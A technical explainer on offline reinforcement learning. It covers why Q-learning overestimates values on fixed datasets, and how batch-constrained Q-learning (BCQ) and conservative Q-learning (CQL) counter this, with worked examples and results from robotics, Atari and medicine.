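# Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning in offline reinforcement learning, and their use under safety constraints

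## Why does Q-learning fail on a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The program usually acts, observes the result, adjusts its decision rule and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, it has to derive a decision rule using only a fixed record of decisions that a person or another program made. This is attractive where experiments are dangerous or expensive and records are plentiful, as in medicine, driving and robotics.

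Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning by trial, can be applied to a fixed dataset because its update rule works on any recorded decision, whoever made it. But it often produces a decision rule far worse than the one behind the data and greatly overestimates how well that rule will do. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) diagnosed this failure and proposed batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which chooses only among actions that resemble the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. According to *SMAC* (2026), errors in value estimates are still the main problem that offline methods try to overcome.

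### States, actions and values

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, for example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) set out to learn a dosing rule for glucocorticoids, steroids whose effect in sepsis varies from patient to patient. They used the records of adult sepsis patients in the MIMIC-IV hospital database and divided each patient's course into 24-hour steps. At each step the patient is in some condition, a doctor gives some dose (perhaps none), and a day later the patient is in another condition.

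The formal model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (here, the patient's measurements), a set of actions a (the doses), a probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward is whatever number the designer wants to maximise, which in a hospital might be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

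A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It is usually judged by its expected return, which is the expected value of the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read reinforcement learning studies, explains that a discount factor near 1 favours long-term outcomes such as mortality, while one near 0 favours quick physiological improvement.

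The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

In words, a decision is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the situation it leads to. Q-learning looks for the best possible policy, so it replaces π(s′) with whichever action currently has the highest estimate. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s′) it moves Q(s, a) some way towards the target

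r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. The target contains the algorithm's own current estimate, a practice that researchers call bootstrapping. If a table can hold one number per state and action, and the learner keeps visiting every pair, the estimates converge to the true optimal values (given suitable step sizes).

Most real problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network called the critic estimates the Q-values. If the actions are continuous, like a dose in milligrams or the torque on a joint, finding the action with the highest Q-value is hard, so a second network, called the actor, learns to output actions with high estimated Q-values. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is one such actor-critic algorithm.

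The policy that produced a dataset is called its behaviour policy. For hospital records, this is a mixture of what many doctors did. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can in principle learn about one policy from data that another produced. But the off-policy algorithms in common use keep collecting data as they train. They act using a slightly randomised version of the current policy, add the results to a store (the replay buffer) and train on that, so the data stay close to what the current policy does. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed and the policy is deployed only after training ends. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this may be the only viable approach for patient care, since deploying a partially trained policy on patients would be unacceptable.

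### Values for actions nobody took

Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the doctors, a policy must sometimes choose differently from them, and the dataset doesn't show what would have happened if they had made that choice.

The problem lies in the action a′ used to compute the target. The state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′ all come from the dataset, but the algorithm chooses a′, and it may choose a dose that no doctor ever gave to such a patient. The critic still outputs a value for that dose, because a network outputs a number for any input. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting error extrapolation error. Kumar and colleagues point out that during training it concerns only unfamiliar actions, because every s′ in a target is a state from the dataset. The policy meets unfamiliar states only later, when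 it is in use and its actions lead to states outside the dataset.

Fujimoto and colleagues trace the error to three sources:

- **Absent data.** If the dataset holds nothing close to the pair (s′, a′), the estimate for it can be arbitrarily bad.
- **Model bias.** The algorithm averages over the next states that happen to be in the dataset, not over the true probabilities. If two patients in some condition received a high dose and both recovered, the data imply that recovery is certain. In a deterministic world a single observation would settle the matter, but in a random one it may take infinitely many.
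- **Training mismatch.** Training minimises the average error over the dataset, so common decisions dominate it. A policy that favours rare decisions then relies on the critic where training shaped it least. Reweighting the data towards the new policy's choices does not help if those choices are missing from the data.

The estimates come out too high rather than too low because the target takes a maximum over actions. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates average 0, but the largest of the ten is about 1.5 on average. The target uses only the largest estimate, so it ignores underestimated actions and passes the overestimate back to the preceding state.

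Overestimating an action's value does limited harm when the agent learns online, and even some good, because it leads the agent to explore. The agent tries the action, gets a worse result than it predicted, and lowers the estimate at the next update. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't try the action, so the estimate isn't corrected this way. The policy continues to prefer the action, and its inflated value remains in the targets used for later updates.

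### A state that loops to itself

A very small example shows how far such an error can grow. Take a single state and an action that leads back to the same state with reward 0. The dataset contains this action and no other. A second action, absent from the data, is also worth nothing, but the critic always rates it d higher than the first because of the way the network generalises. Call the estimate for the seen action q. The unseen action then has the estimate q + d, the maximum selects it, and the target for the seen action becomes 0 + γ(q + d). The estimate stops moving when

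q = γ(q + d), which gives q = γd / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.5, q converges to 4.5, although the true value is 0. If q starts at 0 and each update sets it equal to its target, it goes to 0.45, then 0.855, then about 1.22, and continues rising toward 4.5. An error of 0.5 in the value of one action has caused an error of 4.5 in the value of another, even though the data for the second action were perfect. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the same initial error of 0.5 leads to an error of 49.5.

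The assumption doing the work here is the constant gap. In a table, the entry for the unseen action would never change. It would stay at 0.5, say, and the seen action would settle at a harmless 0.45. A network shares its parameters between the two actions, so an update that raises one estimate tends to raise the other. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this loop self-excitation and worked out when it has no ceiling. In the simplest case, suppose that an update raises the seen estimate by one unit. If the unseen estimate rises by more than 1/γ units, the target recedes faster than the estimate approaches it, and both grow without bound. (In the looping state the unseen estimate rises by exactly one unit, which is why q stops at 4.5.)

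Ordinary networks can easily cross that threshold. In a two-dimensional test case, Yue and colleagues found that a change in the prediction at one point changed the prediction at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. In their diverging runs, the policy's actions accordingly drifted to the edge of the permitted range. They also used the theory to predict when one run would collapse. From the growth between steps 450 and 500, they correctly predicted a collapse at step 605.

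They also found that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic, weakens the long-distance coupling. On standard locomotion datasets cut down to 1% of their size, it raised the total score of TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with an added imitation term, from 70 to 228 over nine tasks. It changed little on the full datasets. So how the critic generalises is part of the cause, along with the gaps in the data.

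Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give the accumulation in general form. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error in a Q-value after k rounds of updating, and δₖ(s, a) the new error that round k introduces. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ].

Each round of updates can carry over the worst error at the next state, discounted by γ, and add a new error. Even if each round adds at most δ, the total error can approach δ / (1 − γ), the same multiplier as in the looping state. The new errors are likely to be large on out-of-distribution actions, because training never directly reduces them there.

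A bigger dataset did not fix this when soft actor-critic, another actor-critic algorithm, was trained on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. As the number of samples grew, the actual returns stayed negative and the Q-values stayed enormous.

### Three experiments on a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of this failure using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward without falling. In each of three experiments, a DDPG learner trained on data collected by another DDPG agent and acted in the simulator only for evaluation. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

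In the *final buffer* experiment, the researchers trained an agent for a million steps and stored every transition. They added heavy Gaussian noise to its actions (0.5 instead of the usual 0.1) to give the dataset wide coverage. They then trained a new agent on the full dataset.

In the *concurrent* experiment, two agents trained together for a million steps. Only one interacted with the environment, adding noise of 0.1 to its actions, and both learned from the same growing replay buffer of its experience.

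For the *imitation* experiment, the researchers trained 15 agents, kept the best five as experts, and recorded a million transitions of expert behaviour for a new learner to train on.

The offline learner did significantly worse than the behaviour policy in all three cases. With the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable even though the data were diverse. With expert data, it soon switched to actions the expert never took, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn. Expert data contains few bad actions, so it gives the critic little evidence that bad actions have low value.

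The concurrent result is the most surprising because a large performance gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and data. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two initial policies was enough to cause the gap. Even with shared data, only the acting agent chooses which actions are tried. When its critic overrates an action, the agent takes that action and the outcome is added to the replay buffer. The passive learner's critic also overrates some actions, but their outcomes enter the buffer only if the acting agent happens to try them.

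Offline DDPG did learn well from 5,000 steps of purely random actions on two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. Both tasks have state and action spaces small enough for random actions to cover.

### Failure without runaway values

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent set-up on 57 Atari games with a version of deep Q-learning. The passive learner again generally did worse than the active agent, which they call the tandem effect. Their further tests suggest that overestimation explains only part of this gap. When they gave the passive learner targets computed from the active agent's networks, so that both received the same training signal, the overestimation disappeared but the gap shrank only a little. Even without this change, strong and growing overestimation had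 appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games.

They conclude that the failure comes from wrong extrapolation to actions that the data cover thinly, and that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent typically took, but different values to the others. On average, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states.

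A two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows how this can happen without an inflated target. Action a₁ earns a reward of 1 in state s₀, and every other choice earns 0. The dataset contains one pass of the optimal behaviour, a₁ in s₀ and then a₀ in s₁. An older method, which estimates values by averaging over similar recorded states, correctly values these two state-action pairs at 1/(1 − γ²) and γ/(1 − γ²), or about 5.26 and 4.74 when γ is 0.9. But it has only one example of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. Because a₁ has the higher value, the policy also chooses it in s₁, where it earns nothing.

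Runaway estimates are therefore a common and severe symptom, but correcting them does not necessarily fix the policy. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive learner's training data came from its own actions, and disappeared when half did. An offline learner cannot collect such data, so a remedy has to restrict which actions the policy may choose, or change the values that the critic gives to unseen ones.

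### Copying the data

The simplest way to avoid untried actions is to not estimate values. Behavioural cloning instead trains a model to predict, from the state, the action that the behaviour policy took. For continuous actions, training can minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends behavioural cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a sophisticated method cannot beat it, either the data hold too little information for reliable improvement or the method is overfitting its value estimates. On the expert data in Fujimoto and colleagues' imitation experiment, behavioural cloning did better than every other method they tried.

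Even when the recorded decisions are optimal, a small mistake can take a cloned policy into a state that the data do not cover, where it makes more mistakes. Levine and colleagues cite a bound showing that if a clone errs with probability ε per step on familiar states, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε. The growth would be only Hε if the clone could also collect the correct actions for the states it reaches itself. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, and ignoring constant factors, that would reduce the expected number of mistakes from 100 to one.

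The main reason to look beyond cloning, though, is that a clone is only about as good as whoever it copies. Bista illustrates this with invented numbers. A log holds 100,000 decisions by a network controller. About 97% are cautious, with an average reward of 16, and 3% are aggressive, with an average reward of 21. A clone mostly reproduces the cautious decisions and earns about 16. A method that estimates values could favour the aggressive 3%, but that may be a mistake, since their higher reward may be an artefact of how an old controller operated.

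The same doubt applies to medical records, where doctors choose treatments according to how ill the patient is. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that earlier clinical work often used strategies that may produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

The limits of imitation are more obvious with noisy data. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 100,000 transitions from experts that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to their remaining actions. Both imitation and standard deep reinforcement learning did poorly on this dataset.

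Value estimates also let a method combine parts of different records. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without new data. In a hospital, one patient may have had the right treatment on the first day and the wrong one on the second, and another patient the reverse. A method that values each day's decision separately can keep the good decision from each record if its value estimates are accurate.

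## How does batch-constrained Q-learning keep to actions in the data?

Ordinary Q-learning sets its target by taking a maximum over every action available in the next state, whether or not anyone took it there. Batch-constrained Q-learning shortens the list. In the tabular version, which Fujimoto and colleagues call BCQL, the target for a recorded step (s, a, r, s′) is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs only over actions a′ for which the dataset contains the pair (s′, a′). The finished policy chooses from the same short list. If the doctors in the records gave patients in some condition either no steroid or a medium dose, BCQL compares those two options and ignores the high dose, whatever number the table holds for it.

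In the looping state described earlier, the data contain one worthless action, and the critic overrates an absent one by 0.5. BCQL leaves the absent action out of the maximum, so the target for the recorded action is γq, where q is the critic's current estimate for that action. If q starts at 4.5 and γ is 0.9, repeated updates lower it to 4.05, then to about 3.65, and towards the true value of 0. The critic still overrates the absent action, but that estimate no longer enters any target, and the policy cannot select the action.

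The rule also prevents the failure in the two-state example, where the policy failed even though the recorded pairs had correct values. The only action the dataset contains for s₁ is a₀, so the policy takes a₀ there, returns to s₀ and collects its reward.

### What the theorems guarantee

Fujimoto and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that ordinary tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the optimal values for an imaginary decision process built from the data. In that process, the probability of reaching s′ from (s, a) is the share of recorded (s, a) cases that led to s′. Any state-action pair absent from the data ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the table starts at 0.5 for an untried dose, that dose's value stays at 0.5 after training.

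Estimates go wrong where the imaginary process differs from the real one. Two definitions help describe when a policy avoids these errors. A policy is *batch-constrained* if the dataset contains every state-action pair that the policy can reach. A dataset is *coherent* if it records an action taken from every next state it contains, except where the episode ended. A dataset of complete episodes is always coherent.

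Theorem 2 covers deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. In these environments, the learner can calculate a policy's exact value from the data for every possible reward function if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. Such a policy exists whenever the dataset is coherent and includes the starting state, since the learner can at least follow one recorded episode to its end.

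Theorem 3 also holds in stochastic environments, but it assumes that every state-action pair is visited infinitely often. Under that assumption the constraint excludes no actions, so BCQL converges to the true optimum, as ordinary Q-learning does.

By Theorem 4, the relevant result for offline learning, BCQL converges to the best batch-constrained policy in a deterministic environment with a coherent dataset, even if the data cover few of the possible actions. Each complete recorded episode uses only state-action pairs in the data, so the learned policy earns at least as much as the best recorded episode from the same state. It can earn more than any of them by switching between episodes at states they share.

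The result requires a deterministic environment, because model bias remains in a stochastic one. Suppose a standard treatment succeeded in 50 of 100 recorded cases, and a doctor once tried a rival treatment that has a true success rate of 10% but happened to work that time. BCQL values the rival at 1 and the standard treatment at 0.5, so it picks the rival. The constraint doesn't prevent this, because the rival is in the data.

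### Deep BCQ

With continuous measurements, almost no state occurs twice, so looking up the actions recorded in s′ would usually return a single action, leaving BCQL with no alternatives to compare. Deep BCQ replaces the lookup with a generative model, trained on the dataset, that generates actions like those the behaviour policy took in similar states.

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder with two networks. The encoder turns a recorded state and action into a normal distribution over a short vector z. The decoder takes the state and a z drawn from that distribution and outputs an action. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and the recorded action, while a second loss term keeps the distributions of z close to a standard normal. After training, the decoder alone can produce a plausible action from a state and a random z, and different draws of z give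 different actions.

In BCQ, z has twice as many components as the action. When sampling, the algorithm clips each component to between −0.5 and 0.5, which limits how much the proposed actions differ from actions in the data. This range is narrow, since a standard normal variable falls outside it about 62% of the time.

One round of training, with the default settings from the paper's supplement, goes as follows:

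1. The algorithm draws 100 recorded steps and updates the autoencoder on them.
2. For each next state s′, the decoder proposes n = 10 candidate actions.
3. A perturbation network adjusts each candidate, moving no component by more than a fixed amount Φ in either direction.
4. Two critics, which started from different random parameters, estimate the value of every adjusted candidate. (For targets, the algorithm uses slowly updated copies of these networks.)
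5. The algorithm combines the two estimates for each candidate, giving the lower one more weight, and takes the best candidate:

   y = r + γ maxᵢ [ λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂) ], with λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.99.

6. Both critics move towards the target y, and the perturbation network moves towards adjustments that raise the first critic's estimate.

The weighting in step 5 penalises disagreement between the critics. Suppose the critics give one candidate values of 10 and 2, and another 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, but its weighted value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, while the second's is 5.25. Critics tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the weighting favours actions that lead to states that are common in the data. When the finished policy acts, it generates and adjusts ten candidates in the same way and takes the one with the highest value under the first critic.

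Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether critic disagreement alone, without a generative model, could keep a policy to the actions in the data. Using the expert data for Hopper, they trained policies to choose the actions on which an ensemble of four or ten critics agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policies did not keep to the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

### Between cloning and Q-learning

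The settings n and Φ determine how far the policy can depart from the data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy takes the action the generative model proposes, which is behavioural cloning. With very many candidates and a Φ that spans the whole action range, the policy can choose any action, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. Fujimoto and colleagues found that a larger Φ lowered performance on expert data and made the value estimates less stable. A large Φ is most likely to do harm on expert data, because almost any departure from them is a mistake.

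In *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) removed the perturbation network to isolate the effect of n, the number of candidate actions. They prove that, in the tabular case, one candidate gives the value of the behaviour policy and more candidates never give a worse policy. As n grows, the policy approaches the best one that uses only actions with nonzero probability under the behaviour policy.

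They also bound the loss from a finite n. Let Δ be the largest gap in any state between the value of the best supported action and the expected value of the best of n draws. The loss is at most Δγ/(1 − γ), or 99Δ when γ = 0.99. The gap can be large if good actions are rare. An action that makes up 3% of decisions appears at least once in ten draws only 26% of the time, and in a hundred draws 95% of the time.

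When the generative model is imperfect, however, drawing more candidates is risky. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022), enough draws will cover nearly the whole action space, which brings back the ordinary Q-learning target. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried between 5 and 400 candidates on simulated robots. In several settings, scores rose with the number of candidates, as the theory predicts, but they tended to fall on mixtures of mediocre and expert data. Very few candidates were often enough. On random HalfCheetah data, for example, choosing the best of five random actions at each step raised the return from 0 to about 2,000.

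### Results on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three datasets on which DDPG had failed (final buffer, concurrent and imitation), using HalfCheetah and Walker2d (a two-legged robot) as well as Hopper. They also tested it on the noisy expert recordings, which they call imperfect demonstrations. They compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of deep Q-learning that split each action dimension into ten bins, and two forms of behavioural cloning, one of which was BCQ's own autoencoder. They used the same settings for BCQ throughout.

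BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task. It also beat all the other methods, except behavioural cloning on pure expert data. Its value estimates stayed stable where those of DDPG and deep Q-learning diverged.

On the imperfect demonstrations, BCQ did much better than the noisy demonstrator within few training steps. This is good evidence that the critics can separate good actions from bad ones within the data, because the cloned autoencoder samples actions from the same distribution and did poorly. It is weaker evidence that BCQ can improve on an expert, because the demonstrator's noise was artificial and a policy could beat the demonstrator just by leaving the noise out.

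BCQ also learned the pendulum and two-joint arm tasks from random actions, with no competent behaviour to imitate, and did better than DDPG on the arm.

### A threshold for discrete actions

When there are only a few possible actions, a network can output the probability of each one, and the machinery for proposing and adjusting candidates becomes unnecessary. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built a discrete BCQ on this basis. A cloning network G estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action, and the policy may choose action a only if

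G(a | s) / maxₐ′ G(a′ | s) > τ.

The default threshold τ is 0.3. If the estimated probabilities of four actions are 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, their ratios to the largest are 1, 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. Only the first two ratios exceed the threshold, so the policy may choose only between those two actions. If the behaviour policy chose evenly among 18 actions, all 18 would pass, even though each has a probability below 6%. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and one close to 1 leaves only the most common action. The maximum in the training target is also taken only over actions that pass the filter.

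For the comparison, the researchers trained a deep Q-learning agent online for 10 million steps on each of nine Atari games and then used it to record 10 million new transitions. For most of each dataset, the agent chose 20% of its actions at random, and for the rest it chose almost none at random. Discrete BCQ outperformed every other offline method tested on all nine games. Standard deep Q-learning and two variants of it did poorly. Earlier work had found such methods adequate, but it used 50 million transitions from an agent's whole training history, which are much more varied than data from one fixed policy.

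On most games, though, discrete BCQ only matched the noise-free performance of the agent that had recorded the data. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true offline reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the result on the imperfect demonstrations, where much of the possible gain also comes from removing noise.

### Density and support

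A policy can stay close to the data in two senses. A density constraint requires the policy to take each action about as often as the behaviour policy did. A support constraint allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds some small ε, even if the policy takes that action every time.

The difference between a density constraint and a support constraint matters when the behaviour policy is poor, as it would be if the 3% of aggressive decisions in the network controller's log were better than the 97% of cautious ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much two distributions differ. For a policy that is always aggressive, its value relative to this behaviour policy is ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5. A density constraint that caps the divergence at 1 would forbid that policy, while a support constraint with ε = 0.01 would allow it.

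Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, express this limit as a ceiling. If the KL divergence is at most 2ε and rewards lie between 0 and R, then

return of π ≤ return of the behaviour policy + 2R√ε / (1 − γ)².

A density constraint ties the result to the average quality of the data, even when the data contain optimal decisions. However, the ceiling is very loose, so the formula shows the direction of this effect but little about its size. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100R in total, and the added term exceeds that once ε is above 0.000025.

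Researchers disagree about which kind of constraint BCQ imposes. Mao and colleagues class it as a support method. In their 2019 work on accumulating errors, Kumar and colleagues argue that it implicitly matches the density of the data, much as cloning does. Both views can be reasonable because the strength of the constraint depends on the number of candidates. Choosing the best of n draws can make an action at most n times as frequent as it is under the generative model. With unlimited draws, this cap disappears and only support matters. With the default of ten, an action that the model proposes 3% of the time can be chosen at most 26% of the time, unless the perturbation network shifts a nearby candidate to it.

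Kumar and colleagues proposed a method called BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) to enforce support more directly. BEAR trains an actor to output actions with high estimated values, subject to a limit of 0.05 on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the actor's actions and those of the behaviour policy. The MMD compares two samples through a similarity score k that falls with distance:

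MMD² = average k within the first sample + average k within the second − 2 × average k between them.

With many samples, the MMD detects any difference in density. BEAR deliberately uses only four or five, too few to reveal a distribution's shape. In simulations with up to about ten samples, the MMD was slightly smaller between samples from a normal distribution and a uniform distribution over the same range than between two sets of samples from the same normal distribution. The constraint therefore penalises the actor for leaving the range of actions in the data, but does little to stop it from changing how often it takes actions within that range.

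The theory behind BEAR describes the choice of constraint as a trade-off. If Π is the set of policies that the constraint allows, the expected long-run shortfall from the optimum is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C(Π) δ̄ + ((1 − γ)/γ) α(Π) ].

Here δ̄ is the worst new error that an update can introduce under an allowed policy, averaged over the data. C(Π) measures how far allowed policies can lead from the states in the data, and α(Π) measures what is lost if Π leaves out the best policy. Allowing more policies raises C and lowers α. Unlike the theorems for BCQL, this bound allows for errors in the value estimates and for random transitions.

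Kumar and colleagues compared BEAR with BCQ on a million transitions per task. On data from a partly trained policy, BEAR did much better, and BCQ's results were often close to those of behavior cloning. On data from a random policy, BCQ did poorly, while even an unconstrained actor-critic method often did well. Every action is equally likely in such data, so no action is out of distribution and a strict constraint only hinders learning. On near-optimal data, BCQ did well.

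The evidence for the MMD is weaker. Replacing it with a KL constraint gave worse results on Hopper and Walker2d even after extensive tuning, but faster learning on HalfCheetah, and using four samples instead of ten helped only a little. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that BEAR relies on a property of small samples that its designers found by experiment. They instead estimate the data's density with an autoencoder and penalise the actor directly for low-density actions. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes numerical instability in BEAR on some narrow datasets. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the choice between MMD and KL mattered far less in later experiments than an extensive search over settings. The distinction between density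 and support is sound, but BEAR's advantage over BCQ may come as much from tuning as from the MMD.

### Dependence on the generative model

How closely deep BCQ keeps to the data depends on the actions its autoencoder proposes. If the autoencoder outputs an action unlike anything in the data, the critics have to extrapolate again, and taking the maximum favours whichever proposal they overestimate most. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, after slight changes to the settings, BCQ's value estimates became unstable on some seeds of the concurrent HalfCheetah task after 750,000 or more updates. They suspected that the autoencoder had begun to propose unfamiliar actions. BCQ still performed well in these runs, which they attributed to its similarity to behavioural cloning.

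To isolate the effect of the model, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran their simplified BCQ with an autoencoder and with an autoregressive model, which generates an action one component at a time. The two models scored almost identically at plain behavior cloning. But BCQ's scores were much lower with the autoencoder, in most cases below BEAR's published scores, and no longer rose steadily with n. A good cloning score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to draw many candidates from. Cloning uses one typical draw, whereas BCQ searches many draws for the highest estimated value and so finds the model's rare mistakes.

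Mao and colleagues try to avoid the model by allowing any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. This distance is smaller around actions that turned out well.

### Rare states and rare actions

Even with a perfect generative model, BCQ would check how likely an action is in a given state but not how often the state occurs. If the data contain a state only once, the single action recorded there has an estimated probability of 1 and passes any threshold. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) constructs small random decision processes in which this misleads BCQL and tabular BEAR. In one of them, more data made the earlier algorithms worse for a while, because rare events began to appear in the dataset and the algorithms relied on values based on a handful of cases until the samples became very large.

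BEAR's theory has the same weakness. Its bound on C(Π) includes a term proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency in the data of the rarest state an allowed policy can reach. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and f = 0.001, that term multiplies the bound by about 98,000.

Liu and colleagues propose setting a threshold on how often a state and action appear together in the data, and giving any pair below it the lowest possible value. They prove, without assuming a deterministic environment, that the resulting policy comes close to the best one that rarely leaves well-covered pairs. They also repeated the imperfect-demonstrations experiment on a newer version of Hopper. BCQ at first outperformed both cloning and DDPG, then lost its gains as training continued. It kept them when the researchers added a filter that ignored the estimated future value of the rarest 2% of states. The test covered only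 one robot and five seeds, but the filter was the only change.

The constraint can instead be too strict for rare actions in common states. Suppose that doctors treating a common condition choose one drug 70% of the time and another 10% of the time. The ratio is 0.14, so discrete BCQ with its default threshold never chooses the second drug. In a million records, that excludes a treatment with 100,000 recorded outcomes, however good they were. Lowering τ to 0.1 would allow the second drug, but it would also allow drugs with the same share of prescriptions in conditions for which the data include only a few dozen patients.

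## How does conservative Q-learning lower the values of unseen actions?

CQL adds a penalty to the critic's training that lowers the values of actions that look better than the data justify. Its policy may still choose any action, whereas BCQ stops the policy from choosing unfamiliar actions but leaves the critic's values for them uncorrected. Kumar and colleagues introduced CQL in 2020 and implemented it by adding about 20 lines of code to standard deep Q-learning and actor-critic programs.

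### The loss, term by term

A critic learns by minimising a loss. In ordinary training this is the Bellman error,

½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))² ],

where the average runs over the recorded steps and y(s, a) is the target, computed with the previous round's critic. An unseen action never appears as a in this average, so nothing in the loss corrects its value.

CQL adds a term that does reach unseen actions:

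α E[ Q(s, a) ], with s from the dataset and a drawn from μ(a | s).

Here μ is a designer-chosen distribution over actions, and α is a weight. Minimising this term lowers the values of actions that have high probability under μ. The states still come from the dataset, because the targets never use values at other states.

Alone, this term would also lower the values of well-recorded actions, so a third term pushes recorded actions back up. The complete loss is

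α ( E[Q(s, a)] with a from μ − E[Q(s, a)] with a from the data ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))² ].

Adding the same amount to every action's value in a state does not change the bracketed term, so the penalty depends only on the differences between those values.

### One state and two actions

In a table, each Q(s, a) is a separate number, and the minimum of the loss is where the derivative with respect to each entry is zero. Let π_β(a | s) be the share of the records at s in which the behaviour policy took action a. The entry Q(s, a) has weight μ(a | s) in the term that pushes down, and weight π_β(a | s) in the other two. (The frequency of the state multiplies all three terms and cancels.) So at the minimum

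α μ(a | s) − α π_β(a | s) + π_β(a | s) (Q(s, a) − y(s, a)) = 0,

and dividing by π_β(a | s) gives the CQL update:

Q̂(s, a) = y(s, a) − α ( μ(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 ).

An action that is more common under μ than in the data loses value, and one that is less common under μ gains some.

Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the episode ends after either, so the target is the true value. The data contain the first action 90% of the time, μ picks each action with equal probability, and α is 0.1.

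| | First action | Second action | Average under μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Share of the data | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Probability under μ | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Amount subtracted | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CQL estimate | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The estimate for the first action is slightly too high. But a policy that chooses evenly, as μ does, has a true value of 0.90 and an estimated value of 0.72, so the estimate of the *policy's* value is a lower bound. The behaviour policy's estimated value stays equal to its true value of 0.98.

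The lower bound holds only for the policy that μ describes. A policy that always takes the first action is worth 1.00, but this critic's estimate for it is 1.04. If μ put all its probability on the first action, the estimates would be 0.99 for the first action and 0.90 for the second. The bound would then hold for that policy, and the only overestimate would be for the second action, which the policy never takes. As the policy changes during training, μ has to change with it.

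Without the term that pushes recorded actions up, the estimates would be 0.94 and 0.30. Both are below the true values, but their average under μ falls to 0.62, which is further below the true average than necessary. In tests on Hopper, dropping this term cut the average return from 1,866 to 1,028 on data from a single partly trained policy. Dropping it made almost no difference when that policy's data was mixed with an expert's.

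### Letting the critic choose μ

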